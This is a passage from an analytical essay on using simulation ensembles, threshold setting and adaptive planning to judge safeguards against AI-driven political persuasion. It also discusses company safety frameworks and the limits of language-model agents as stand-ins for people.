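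The choice between these measures also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator enforcing that ban needs an outcome measure, but a company testing a model before release can observe the model's tactics much more easily than their eventual effect on society.

Safeguards can also block persuasion that people would want to keep. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) calls persuasion a legitimate and central part of democratic debate that becomes dangerous under particular conditions, such as foreign interference or the manipulation of vulnerable people. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise expect that persuasive AI could be beneficial under the right conditions. If a study doesn't measure how much legitimate persuasion each safeguard blocks, the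 strictest filter will usually look best.

This loss can be large even when a filter is accurate. Suppose 1% of a million persuasive conversations with chatbots are manipulative, and a filter blocks 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks 8,000 manipulative conversations and 49,500 legitimate ones, or about six legitimate conversations for each manipulative one. If 10% of the conversations are manipulative, it blocks 80,000 of them and 45,000 legitimate ones. The example gives the provider safeguard a fixed loss of 0.1, but the real loss would depend on how common manipulation is, which is uncertain.

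### From a formula to a network

The formula for H multiplies averages across the whole public, so it assumes that the people a campaign reaches are as easy to persuade as everyone else. If only one adult in ten is open to persuasion on the issue, a campaign that reaches exactly those people can persuade as many as an untargeted campaign that reaches everybody. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* accounts for differences in susceptibility by simulating how warning labels and obstacles to sharing affect exposure among the users most likely to believe a false story.

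An agent-based model can include such differences and let people influence each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) adapts a well-tested model of how opinions form in networks, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, to cases where AI rewrites what people post. If everyone is equally stubborn, the rule for person i can be written as

x_i(t + 1) = a × x_i(0) + (1 − a) × Σ_j w_ij × f(x_j(t))

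Here x_i(0) is the person's original opinion, and a is the weight they keep on it. The weights w_ij, which add up to 1, describe how much attention the person pays to each contact j. The function f is the change the AI makes to a contact's opinion when it rewrites their post.

Suppose that everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI shifts every post 2 points in one direction. People then move toward the shifted posts, write new posts from their new positions, and the AI shifts those as well. Opinions settle at

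50 + 2 × (1 − a)/a

People end up at 52 if they give half of the weight to their original opinion, and at 58 if they give it a fifth. The same small bias in the AI therefore has four times the effect in the less stubborn population, and a study that measured only people's response to a single post would miss most of that effect.

A more detailed option is to have language models play the people. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulate influence campaigns on a social network with up to 100,000 agents. Some agents are ordinary users, while others run the campaign's accounts under the direction of a hidden manager. A post can affect a user's measured beliefs only after that user sees it, and the program records each exposure. The campaign's effect is the difference between each campaign run and a matching run without the campaign.

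This structure suits tests of safeguards because analysts could add one and trace which exposures it prevented. But Olejnik and colleagues state that the result doesn't estimate persuasion in the real world. The researchers choose the rule that turns an exposure into a change of belief. Analysts would still have to take the rule's strength from experiments on people and vary it widely.

The opinions of language-model agents also depend partly on the underlying model. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports experiments with four language models, five networks and 55 policy statements. Agents whose positions had shifted toward a persuader's later spread that position to others. The formula for H leaves out this secondary spread. But when two persuaders competed, the outcome depended more on the topic and the language model's existing tendencies than on who the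 persuader was. If a safeguard works in a simulation built on one language model and fails in one built on another, the cause may therefore be a difference between the models rather than anything about human behavior.

A study can handle such rival models by treating the choice between them as an uncertain factor. *The Emergence of Climate Change Mitigation Action by Society* (Greeven, Kraan and colleagues, 2016) did this in a simulation of five governments with 100 citizens each. In some futures the governments negotiated cooperatively, and in others they faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each could gain by letting the others cut emissions. When the researchers used PRIM to look for futures with large emission cuts, cooperative negotiation was one of the conditions in the box, which showed that the choice of model affected the outcome.

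For AI influence, one switch could set whether people in the model mostly copy their contacts or grow suspicious of heavily promoted views. Another could set whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. They may not, since Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no clear sign that the effect of covert persuasion grew over time.

### Running each future more than once

Because chance affects the results of an agent-based model, Greeven and colleagues ran each of their 1,000 futures 100 times, which took about three and a half hours on a 12-core workstation. Testing four policies this way would take 400,000 runs, or about 14 hours for a model of similar speed. A simulation with 100,000 language-model agents would be far slower, so analysts would probably run a simpler model for all the futures and use the language-model simulation to check a few important ones.

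Greeven and colleagues used the average of the 100 runs as the result for each future. In *Reading Between the Boxes*, a thesis on a model of how households and firms adapt to flooding, Sher (2024) warns that such averages can hide distinct kinds of behavior and lead to the wrong policy lessons. For example, suppose a campaign shifts opinion by 0.1 in 80 of 100 runs and by 2 in the other 20. The average shift is 0.48, so the policy meets the government's limit of 0.5, even though the shift is four times that limit in one run out of five.

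The analysts could instead record the share of runs in which the policy fails, and let the parties decide how large a share they can accept. Estimating that share precisely can take many runs. With a true failure rate of 20%, 100 runs give a standard error of 4 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 1,600 runs. Futures in which the campaign always dies out need far fewer runs than those in which the outcome varies. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) developed a method that chooses the number of runs automatically, which avoids unnecessary runs in the easy cases.

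### Letting affected groups define failure

The government in the example set its failure standard at 0.5 without consulting anyone. If it had chosen 0.4, the platform safeguard would pass in only 12 futures instead of 14, no better than the provider safeguard. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* points out that scenario discovery usually requires setting a threshold on a single measure in advance, which may be an obstacle when decision makers disagree about what is acceptable.

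A national average can also hide who is harmed. A lasting shift of 0.5 percentage points in a country of 50 million adults could mean that 250,000 people scattered across the population changed their minds. It could also mean that a campaign in a minority language changed the minds of a quarter of a community of one million. Members of that community would probably want a separate standard for their group, and analysts can only report results against it if the model tracks the group from the start.

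Other groups would notice other gaps. People who use companion chatbots could explain which kinds of emotional pressure they find harmful and which kinds of encouragement they would miss. Charities and political campaigns know what a strict filter would prevent them from doing, and content moderators know how often rules go unenforced. Lempert argues that experts, decision makers and the public should develop policies together, through both discussion and analysis. These groups would have to join before the analysts build the model, since they may want to include factors, levers or measures that are hard to add later.

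They also need results quickly enough to discuss them. The emergency planners who helped design *WhatIf* said that if a simulation takes hours, the planning group will have gone home before it finishes. Analysts can avoid this by running the ensemble before a workshop and storing H and the other measures for every run, rather than just a pass or a fail. Participants can then change a failure standard and see the new results immediately. It would be sensible to ask each group for its standard before showing which policy that standard favors, because otherwise people may choose a standard that favors the safeguard they already prefer.

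## Can an ensemble of simulations justify a threshold for action?

A failure standard such as the government's 0.5 points is one kind of threshold. AI companies and regulators also use the word for test results and for warning signs, so people arguing about "the threshold for manipulation" may mean different things:

- A harm limit is the most harm that someone is prepared to accept, such as a lasting shift of 0.5 points in public opinion.
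- A capability threshold is a test result that obliges a company to add safeguards. For example, the rule might apply to any AI model that changes the minds of 4% of the people who talk to it.
- A signpost value is a reading from the outside world, such as a campaign reaching 15% of adults, at which a government or company changes its policy.

A harm limit is a value judgment, so a simulation cannot determine it. Some societies set such limits without calculating anything. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. But once people have chosen a limit, they can use a model to translate it into a capability threshold or a signpost value.

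### From a harm limit to a test score

In the example with 16 futures, the lasting shift is 100 × r × e × k, where r is reach, e is the share of those reached who change their minds, and k is persistence. Without a safeguard, the shift therefore reaches the limit of 0.5 when

e = 0.5 / (100 × r × k)

| Reach | Persistence | Persuaded share at which the shift reaches 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 1.4% |
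| 40% | 30% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 30% | 33.3% |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. Reach accounts for a factor of eight and persistence for a factor of three. Suppose a company tests its model before release and finds that it persuades 5% of people. That result is too high if reach is 40% and harmless if reach is 5%. A more precise test wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in reach and persistence, so a persuasion score alone can't set the trigger.

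The problem gets worse with the ranges the experiments suggest. If reach is 30% and 60% of the effect lasts, the shift hits the limit at a persuaded share of 2.8%. If reach is only 0.2%, no persuaded share is high enough to hit the limit, because persuading everyone reached would move national opinion by at most 0.2 points.

It is also unclear which score to use, because King found that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. A threshold would probably matter most in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, but King says Google DeepMind is still exploring how to run such tests ethically in those situations.

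### Testing a trigger as a lever

A trigger is part of a policy, so analysts can test its level as they would any other policy setting. They simulate many levels in every future and count two kinds of mistake: missed harm, where the shift exceeds the limit but the trigger never fires, and needless restriction, where the trigger fires although the shift would have stayed within the limit anyway.

We can try this on the example by treating every persuaded share from 2% to 10% as equally likely and keeping even odds on the two values of reach and the two values of persistence. Displacement doesn't matter yet, because it only affects how well a safeguard works after the trigger fires.

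| Safeguards required if the persuaded share is at least | Futures with missed harm | Futures with needless restriction | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 4% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 44.3% |
| 6% | 18.2% | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| 8% | 30.7% | 12.5% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 43.2% |

Raising the trigger to about 4.2% avoids three needless restrictions for every additional harm missed. Raising it further only replaces needless restrictions with missed harms, so the combined error rate never falls below 43%.

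Two officials could agree on every assumption in the model and still want very different triggers, because the best level depends on how bad missed harm is compared with needless restriction. If missed harm is more than three times as bad, the trigger should be at 2%, which means requiring safeguards for every model. If it is between one and three times as bad, the trigger should be at about 4.2%. If missed harm is less bad than needless restriction, the government shouldn't restrict anything on the basis of the score.

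Both mistakes also have effects outside the model. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up undetected. After several false alarms, a regulator may find it harder to act on the next warning, even if that one is right.

Counting futures also doesn't account for the size of each shift. A fuller study would add up the excess harm and the losses each restriction causes, and simulate what happens after the trigger activates a safeguard, because the safeguard can fail even if it starts on time.

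### Choosing a trigger when the score isn't enough

The most cautious option is to set the trigger at 1.4%, the value for the worst case in the table, which can't miss harm in the example. But this is below the lowest persuaded share the government considered possible, so every model would set it off, and the rule would in effect be a permanent requirement. Most of the persuasive conversations in the experiments would probably set it off too. A government may have good reasons to impose a permanent requirement, but then it should defend the burden openly instead of presenting the rule as a response to a dangerous test result.

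A better option is to combine the score with reach. If the government assumes that 90% of the effect lasts, the shift reaches 0.5 points when

r × e = 0.5 / (100 × 0.9) = 0.56%

The trigger fires when the campaign has persuaded 0.56% of all adults. A model that persuades 10% of the people it reaches would need safeguards once it reaches 5.6% of adults, and one that persuades 2% would need them at 28%. In the extended example, this rule never misses harm and restricts needlessly in only 6.8% of futures.

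This comparison makes the combined trigger look better than it is, because it assumes that the government can measure reach accurately. Reach is also unknown before release. To address this, a company could release a model on the condition that it adds safeguards when reach passes a level set by the test score. The company or an auditor would then have to keep measuring how many people the persuasion reaches, which is difficult when the persuasion happens in private conversations or when several propagandists use the same model.

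Alternatively, the government can start with a low trigger and raise it as evidence comes in. Learning that reach is 5% would narrow the range in the first table to between 11% and 33%, while learning that persistence is 30% would narrow it only to between 4.2% and 33%, so reach is more useful to study first. It is probably also quicker to study than persistence, since the longest follow-up of persuasion took up to ten months.

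If the trigger starts low, political pressure will mostly be to raise it, because the restrictions burden companies from the first day, while the people they protect may never notice the benefit. Agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify raising the trigger makes it harder to raise it for convenience.

### Planning to change course

Adaptive planning extends this idea from a single trigger to the whole policy. Planners choose signposts to monitor, set a value for each, and decide in advance what to do if a signpost reaches it. They might strengthen a safeguard, add another, or reconsider the whole plan. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these if-then commitments specify who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when action will be needed. They add that a government needs to settle these details well beforehand, including who has the legal authority and the staff to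 act.

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed in 2013, organize such a plan around tipping points, the conditions at which a policy stops meeting its goals. For a dike, the tipping point might be a certain rise in sea level. Planners work out each policy's tipping point, then map which other policies could replace it.

The table below does this for the example by varying reach. It assumes a persuaded share of 10% and persistence of 90%, the high values of both. Each policy keeps the shift within 0.5 points until reach passes the level shown.

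| Policy | Tipping point if displacement is 10% | Tipping point if displacement is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Provider safeguard | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Platform safeguard | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Both | 49.6% | 16.5% |

If displacement is low, the government can begin with the provider safeguard and add the platform safeguard before reach gets to 20%. If displacement is high, the provider safeguard works only until reach is 6.6%, and the two safeguards together work only until it is 16.5%. After that, the government needs a measure that isn't in the table, such as extending the provider safeguard to rival models.

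People who disagree about how fast AI use will grow can still agree on the table of tipping points, because it doesn't include dates. To turn a tipping point into a date, analysts need a growth rate, which they can vary as another uncertain factor. If reach doubles every six months, the provider safeguard gives the government about 11 extra months when displacement is low, but only about six extra weeks when it is high, compared with doing nothing.

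### Signposts that appear too late

A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose displacement is low and the platform safeguard takes a year to pass into law and build. If reach doubles every six months, it quadruples in that year, so the government must start work when reach is about 5%, a quarter of 19.8%. Doing nothing fails at a slightly higher reach than that, so the government must start preparing this second safeguard before it needs the first.

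Delays in measurement make this harder. If the government also needs three months to collect and check data on reach, the starting point falls to 3.5%. At that level, a survey may not be able to distinguish a growing campaign from noise. Companies might see the growth earlier in their own records, but they would have to share those records with the government.

Some signposts may come too late to act on. The harm the government cares about is a lasting shift in opinion, but nobody can measure whether a shift lasts until months after it happens, when an election may be over. A reach signpost might also be too slow if a campaign runs only in the final week before a vote. For such cases, the government needs safeguards that are already in place, or at least ones it can switch on within hours.

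Monitoring also costs money in years when nothing happens. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, live indicators become periodic check-ins that provide no early warning. A simulation of an adaptive plan should therefore include infrequent or wrong readings as well as delays.

### Where companies and the EU draw the line

Google DeepMind has the most explicit capability threshold for manipulation. The third version of its safety framework introduced a Critical Capability Level for models with powerful manipulative capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). The *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), updated in April, still labels this level exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

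The company sets its critical levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. This is similar to working backward from a harm limit, but the framework gives no number for "substantially" or "severe scale" for manipulation. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model that moves opinions by 12 points in one conversation would reach a critical level.

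The framework also includes alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers one but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold, so it can set a low threshold at first and revise it later. But the company makes this judgment itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

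OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its original framework tracked persuasion, and according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached "medium" risk when the company dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
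- Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely tracks the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. Severity is an obvious candidate, because a manipulated election doesn't in itself kill anyone or destroy property. The 24-fold range also partly supports an objection about measurement, since a persuasion score alone tracks harm poorly. That is a reason to measure reach as well, but it doesn't show that the harm is small.

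OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe similarly suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion hadn't even become a research category, which is for risks that don't yet meet the criteria but deserve more study.

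OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published to meet its legal obligations. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines three capability tiers for each of the others, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This makes sense for reach, which nobody can observe before release, but a company that relies on monitoring needs signposts that appear in time to act, and the framework doesn't set any for manipulation.

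In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The reasons reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) concern hacking, so they give little indication of whether the new version will cover persuasion again.

Both companies also consider what their competitors do. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may lower its requirements for the risks it tracks if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it has to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. For manipulation, this reasoning depends on displacement. When displacement is 80%, a provider safeguard reduces the shift by only 16%, so little protection is lost if a single company drops it. But if every company reasons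 this way, their decisions keep displacement high, which a simulation that tests one company at a time would not show.

European law has two separate thresholds. One is the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers a technique only if it distorts someone's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and also meets the condition of significant harm. It does not use a test score.

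The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies earlier, when a provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office lists protecting democracy and fundamental rights among the code's objectives, along with health and safety. A shift in public opinion can therefore count as harm under the code even if it causes no deaths or economic damage, so a harm limit like the one in the example is more relevant to the code than to OpenAI's 2025 criteria.

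### The case for and against using simulation

Simulation would make thresholds for action easier to challenge than they are when they rely on words like "substantially". To test a threshold, a company has to write down its harm limit, its ranges for reach and persistence, and how it weighs missed harm against needless restriction. A critic who thinks one of those is wrong can change it and rerun the model.

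An ensemble can also show that a proposed trigger is bad, which requires less agreement than showing that one is right. In the example, officials with very different values should all prefer the combined trigger to a score-only trigger of 4%, provided they can measure reach.

Governments that avoid simulation still have to set thresholds. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Such a rule requires a probability estimate, and people disagree about that estimate for AI.

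Choosing a trigger from simulations still requires probabilities. The table of trigger levels is based on a 50% chance of high reach. At that probability, a trigger based on the score can be worthwhile only if missed harm is at least as bad as needless restriction. If the chance is 10%, missed harm must be at least nine times as bad. A government that published the 4.2% trigger as a finding of the model, without mentioning the 50% chance, would be hiding its most important assumption. The formula may also be wrong, and testing more trigger levels wouldn't reveal that.

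Another objection is that a range can be worse than an arbitrary number. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they didn't know its threshold. Every company could use a report that the danger begins somewhere between 1.4% and 33% as an excuse to choose 33%. Companies' published thresholds already differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

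This is a good reason for regulators to announce a single number, even when the analysis behind it gives a range. They can still publish the assumptions that produced the number and the evidence that would change it. In the example, the government could require safeguards once a campaign has persuaded 0.56% of adults, and explain that this assumes 90% of the effect lasts. If follow-up studies convinced it that no more than 25% lasts, it could raise the threshold to 2% under the same harm limit.

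## How can thousands of runs mislead?

Every threshold in the example comes from a formula that multiplies reach, effect and persistence. An analyst could run it a million times with different values and still learn nothing about a cause of harm that the formula leaves out. More runs reduce the random error in a result, but not the errors that all the runs share.

### A mechanism missing from every run

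The formula describes a campaign that reaches people once, after which some of the effect fades. It has no place for someone who talks to the same AI companion every week for a year. Suppose 5% of adults have such a companion, and a propagandist uses it to promote one side of an issue. Each week it changes the minds of 0.5% of the users it hasn't yet persuaded, and because the conversations continue, these changes last. After 52 weeks it has persuaded

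1 − (1 − 0.005)^52 = 23%

of its users, which is a shift of about 1.15 points among all adults. A single conversation with the same reach and effect would shift opinion by at most 0.025 points.

The table adds this 1.15 to the shift in each of the 16 futures. This assumes that the platform safeguard can't affect private conversations, and that the provider safeguard works as well on companion chatbots as on others.

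| Policy | Futures passed without companions | Futures passed with companions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Provider safeguard | 12 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Platform safeguard | 14 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Both | 15 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The platform safeguard goes from passing almost everywhere to passing nowhere.

Nobody knows whether a companion's influence builds up this way. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that influence built up over eight weeks of covert persuasion, though their chatbot wasn't a companion. The best remedy is to keep both versions of the model and treat the choice between them as an uncertain factor. Using both safeguards then passes in 22 of 32 futures, and most of the futures where it fails combine companions with high displacement.

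Rival models still cover only the mechanisms that somebody has thought of. In January 2014, a levee on the Secchia River in Italy broke during a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it, a cause that engineers don't usually model. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, studied the nearby Po and allowed for such surprises by treating the water level at which each levee breaks as an uncertain factor, whatever the cause.

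An analyst of AI influence could similarly add an unexplained shift that no safeguard reduces. With a shift of 0.15 points, using both safeguards would pass in 13 of the original 16 futures instead of 15. This measures how well a policy tolerates surprises, but it doesn't show how to prevent them.

### Ranges, and factors that move together

RDM analysts often sample each factor evenly across its range and independently of the others. This implicitly assigns weights to the futures, even though it can look neutral.

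Ciullo and colleagues ran 4,500 simulations to compare leaving the Po River's levees alone, raising them and strengthening them. They first assumed that a levee was equally likely to break at any water level within two meters of its top. They then tried 15 other distributions, each a bell curve centered on a different level. Of the five areas that flooded under the existing levees, only one had the same ranking of options under all 16 distributions. In another, strengthening ranked first under the even distribution but under none of the others.

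They didn't need to run the model again, because they could reweight the finished runs:

weight of a run = its probability density under the new distribution / its density under the old one

Suppose a reader of the 16-future example thinks the chance of high reach is 10%, not 50%. Each future with high reach gets a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The platform safeguard fails in two futures, both with high reach, so its failure rate falls from 12.5% to 2.5%. Anyone can do this reweighting in a spreadsheet if the analysts publish their runs. But reweighting can't add futures outside the original range, and the result becomes unreliable if a few runs have most of the weight.

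Links between factors can matter as much as the factors' ranges. For example, the most persuasive AI models might also be the most widely used, or they might be niche products. In the table below, reach and effect are each still high half of the time, but the share of cases in which they match (both high or both low) is set at 20%, 50% or 80%.

| Policy | Failure rate if they match 20% of the time | 50% (independent) | 80% |
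|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 37.5% | 45% |
| Provider safeguard | 17.5% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Platform safeguard | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Both | 2.5% | 6.3% | 10% |

The platform safeguard's failure rate quadruples from the first column to the last, but the order of the policies never changes. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found a similar pattern when they tested 4,611 pollution strategies for the town and its lake. Choosing different futures often changed a strategy's robustness score by more than 10% but usually had little effect on the rankings. The spread of the futures had more effect than their number.

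That is somewhat reassuring for a government that only wants to know which policy is best. But McPhail and colleagues also describe an airport study in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the analysts assumed a narrow range of future demand, and worse when they assumed a wide one.

The choice of futures can also affect what a government decides to monitor. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) sampled four sets of possible futures for the Upper Colorado River, based on recent history, climate projections, reconstructions of the distant past, and a range spanning all three. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, the choice of set strongly affected which water users seemed likely to run short and which factors seemed worth watching. The researchers recommend using several competing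 hypotheses, because nobody can know which set of futures is most plausible. If the hypotheses favor different policies, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Easy futures and weak rivals

A policy can also score well because the analysts left out the futures in which it would fail. If they had assumed that reach could never exceed 15%, using both safeguards would have passed in every future in the example.

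Thousands of runs can mislead without any bad intent. Robalino and Lempert, for example, excluded futures in which a technology spread faster than any energy technology had before. That rule was sensible for power plants, but a similar one for AI influence would exclude persuasion unlike anything people have experienced, which is what Linch worries about.

A better approach is to search for failures well beyond the expected ranges, much as Robalino and Lempert searched for counterexamples, and to require a reason for dismissing each failure. Any policy will fail under sufficiently extreme assumptions, and this approach doesn't settle which reasons are good enough.

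Weak alternatives cause a similar problem when analysts use regret. The provider safeguard's largest regret is 1.51 in the full comparison, but it would be about 0.10 if the only alternative were doing nothing, even though the futures and the safeguard's results would be the same. Analysts can address this by letting each party, including a proposal's critics, submit the strongest policy it can design, though the best policy may still be one that nobody has proposed.

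Leaving out some of the people affected can have the same result. Strengthening the levees on the Po greatly reduced total damage, but sent more water downstream and could flood an area that had stayed dry before. A study of one AI company's users could similarly miss harm that shifts to people outside that group.

### Opponents who choose their response

Unlike floods, people who run influence campaigns can study a safeguard and look for ways around it. The table below uses invented numbers to show the lasting shift in opinion, in percentage points, for three tactics. The provider safeguard covers only one company's model, and the platform safeguard covers only social networks.

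| Tactic | No safeguard | Provider | Platform | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written with the company's model | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Posts written with an open model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Private chats with an open model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Worst | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An analyst who samples the tactics at random gets the average shift. With both safeguards, that average is well within the limit of 0.5 and a quarter lower than with the platform safeguard alone. But an opponent who knows about the safeguards will choose private chats, where the shift is 0.60 under either policy, so adding the provider safeguard doesn't reduce the shift.

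With x for the policy, t for the tactic and f for everything else in the future, the two methods calculate

- sampled reaction: average over t of H(x, t, f)
- opponent who chooses: max over t of H(x, t, f)

The second is less pessimistic than Wald's worst-case rule because it takes the worst case only over what the opponent controls. The public's stubbornness, for example, doesn't depend on what would hurt the government most, so analysts can still sample it.

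Many simulated attackers follow a script. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues propose "red agents" that analysts program with tactics from a public catalog of disinformation methods. If an agent keeps using a tactic that a safeguard has made useless, the safeguard will look better than it is. Analysts could avoid this by having a search algorithm, or a team of people, choose the attack after seeing the safeguard.

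Assuming a perfect opponent may be too pessimistic, since real propagandists have limited budgets and struggle to measure what works. It still makes sense to start there, because a policy that passes that test doesn't need to be tested against weaker opponents using the same tactics. If the policy fails, the analysts can try opponents who take months to switch tactics or who never switch. These tests don't cover tactics missing from the list.

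### Thousands of agents, one language model

One small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, makes the decisions for all 12,278 agents in *WhatIf*. If the agents were independent people answering a survey question on which the public splits 60% to 40%, their result would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. But they aren't independent, because they share whatever their language model gets wrong.

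Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured these errors by having 16 language models estimate the results of 961 survey questions. They count a model as worth r respondents if it is as accurate, on average, as a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

Here G is the model's mean squared error, and V is the average variance of one person's answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents, and a sample of that size would typically miss a 60–40 split by about 10 points. The models are worth roughly half as many respondents under an earlier measure, from *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025).

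Adding more models hardly helped. If their errors had been unrelated, the 16 models would have been worth 207 respondents together, but they were worth only 25. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. For n equally accurate models whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with each other, the combined worth is

r × n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

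If ρ is 0.8, this can never exceed 1.25 times the worth of one model, even with a million models.

Using models from different families may not help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested classifiers that read models' internal states to judge whether claims are true. The rate of false agreement was 8.4% for pairs of models from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families, although a few weaker models may have inflated the second figure.

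A regulator mainly wants to know the difference between two policies, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested a similar idea by comparing countries, using six language models and 60 survey questions. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country, so it canceled out. Even so, 64% of the comparisons that the data could settle were wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

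Errors won't cancel if a safeguard changes what the language model misjudges, as may happen with emotional manipulation. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight language models on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's view and the other hadn't. Playing the original poster, the models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, when guessing would have misjudged about half. They also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did. A simulation built on such models could underestimate both the influence of a chatbot that plays on guilt and the benefit of a filter that stops it.

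Long simulations can also drift away from human behavior, because every round after the first starts from opinions that the model invented. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read comments on three topics, then had six language models simulate each person. All six models failed when they had to invent the person's starting opinion. When the models were given the real one, five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction, though they changed their opinions more often than people did and by smaller amounts.

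Chatbots may also change their positions too easily to stand in for people in an argument. In the conversations studied in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's shifted by an average of 1.2 points on the rating scale.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that language-model agents vary less than people do, so proportions can be wrong even when averages are right. This matters if most of the harm falls on a small, very susceptible group. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents could match the outcomes of human groups without matching individual behavior. A simulation that reproduces a past election might therefore still be wrong about the effects of a new safeguard.

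The strongest evidence for using simulated people comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. This could be very useful for choosing which messages or warnings to test on people. But a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate effect sizes.

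Real people's answers help much more than extra models. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 31 respondents, and adding 12 other models raised that number by only 1.5. Giving Claude the real results for half of the survey's questions raised the number to about 50 for the other half. A study of AI influence would therefore probably gain more from a small experiment on people than from another million agents. But no experiment can show how the public will behave after living with a safeguard for years.

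### Can analysts steer the result?

Without reporting a false number, an analyst in the 16-future example could choose a ranking measure to favor either the provider safeguard or the use of both safeguards. Ranking the policies by average loss puts the provider safeguard first, while ranking them by largest regret puts the use of both safeguards first.

Small choices can have large effects too. When Barnett and colleagues rated the cost of measures against political manipulation, they agreed only moderately. If any one of them thought a measure wasn't viable, it got the worst score, whatever the others thought. Legal action against news organizations that spread fake news got this score, perhaps for good legal reasons. But the public had given it about as high a priority as letting people control their newsfeeds, which was rated fairly cheap.

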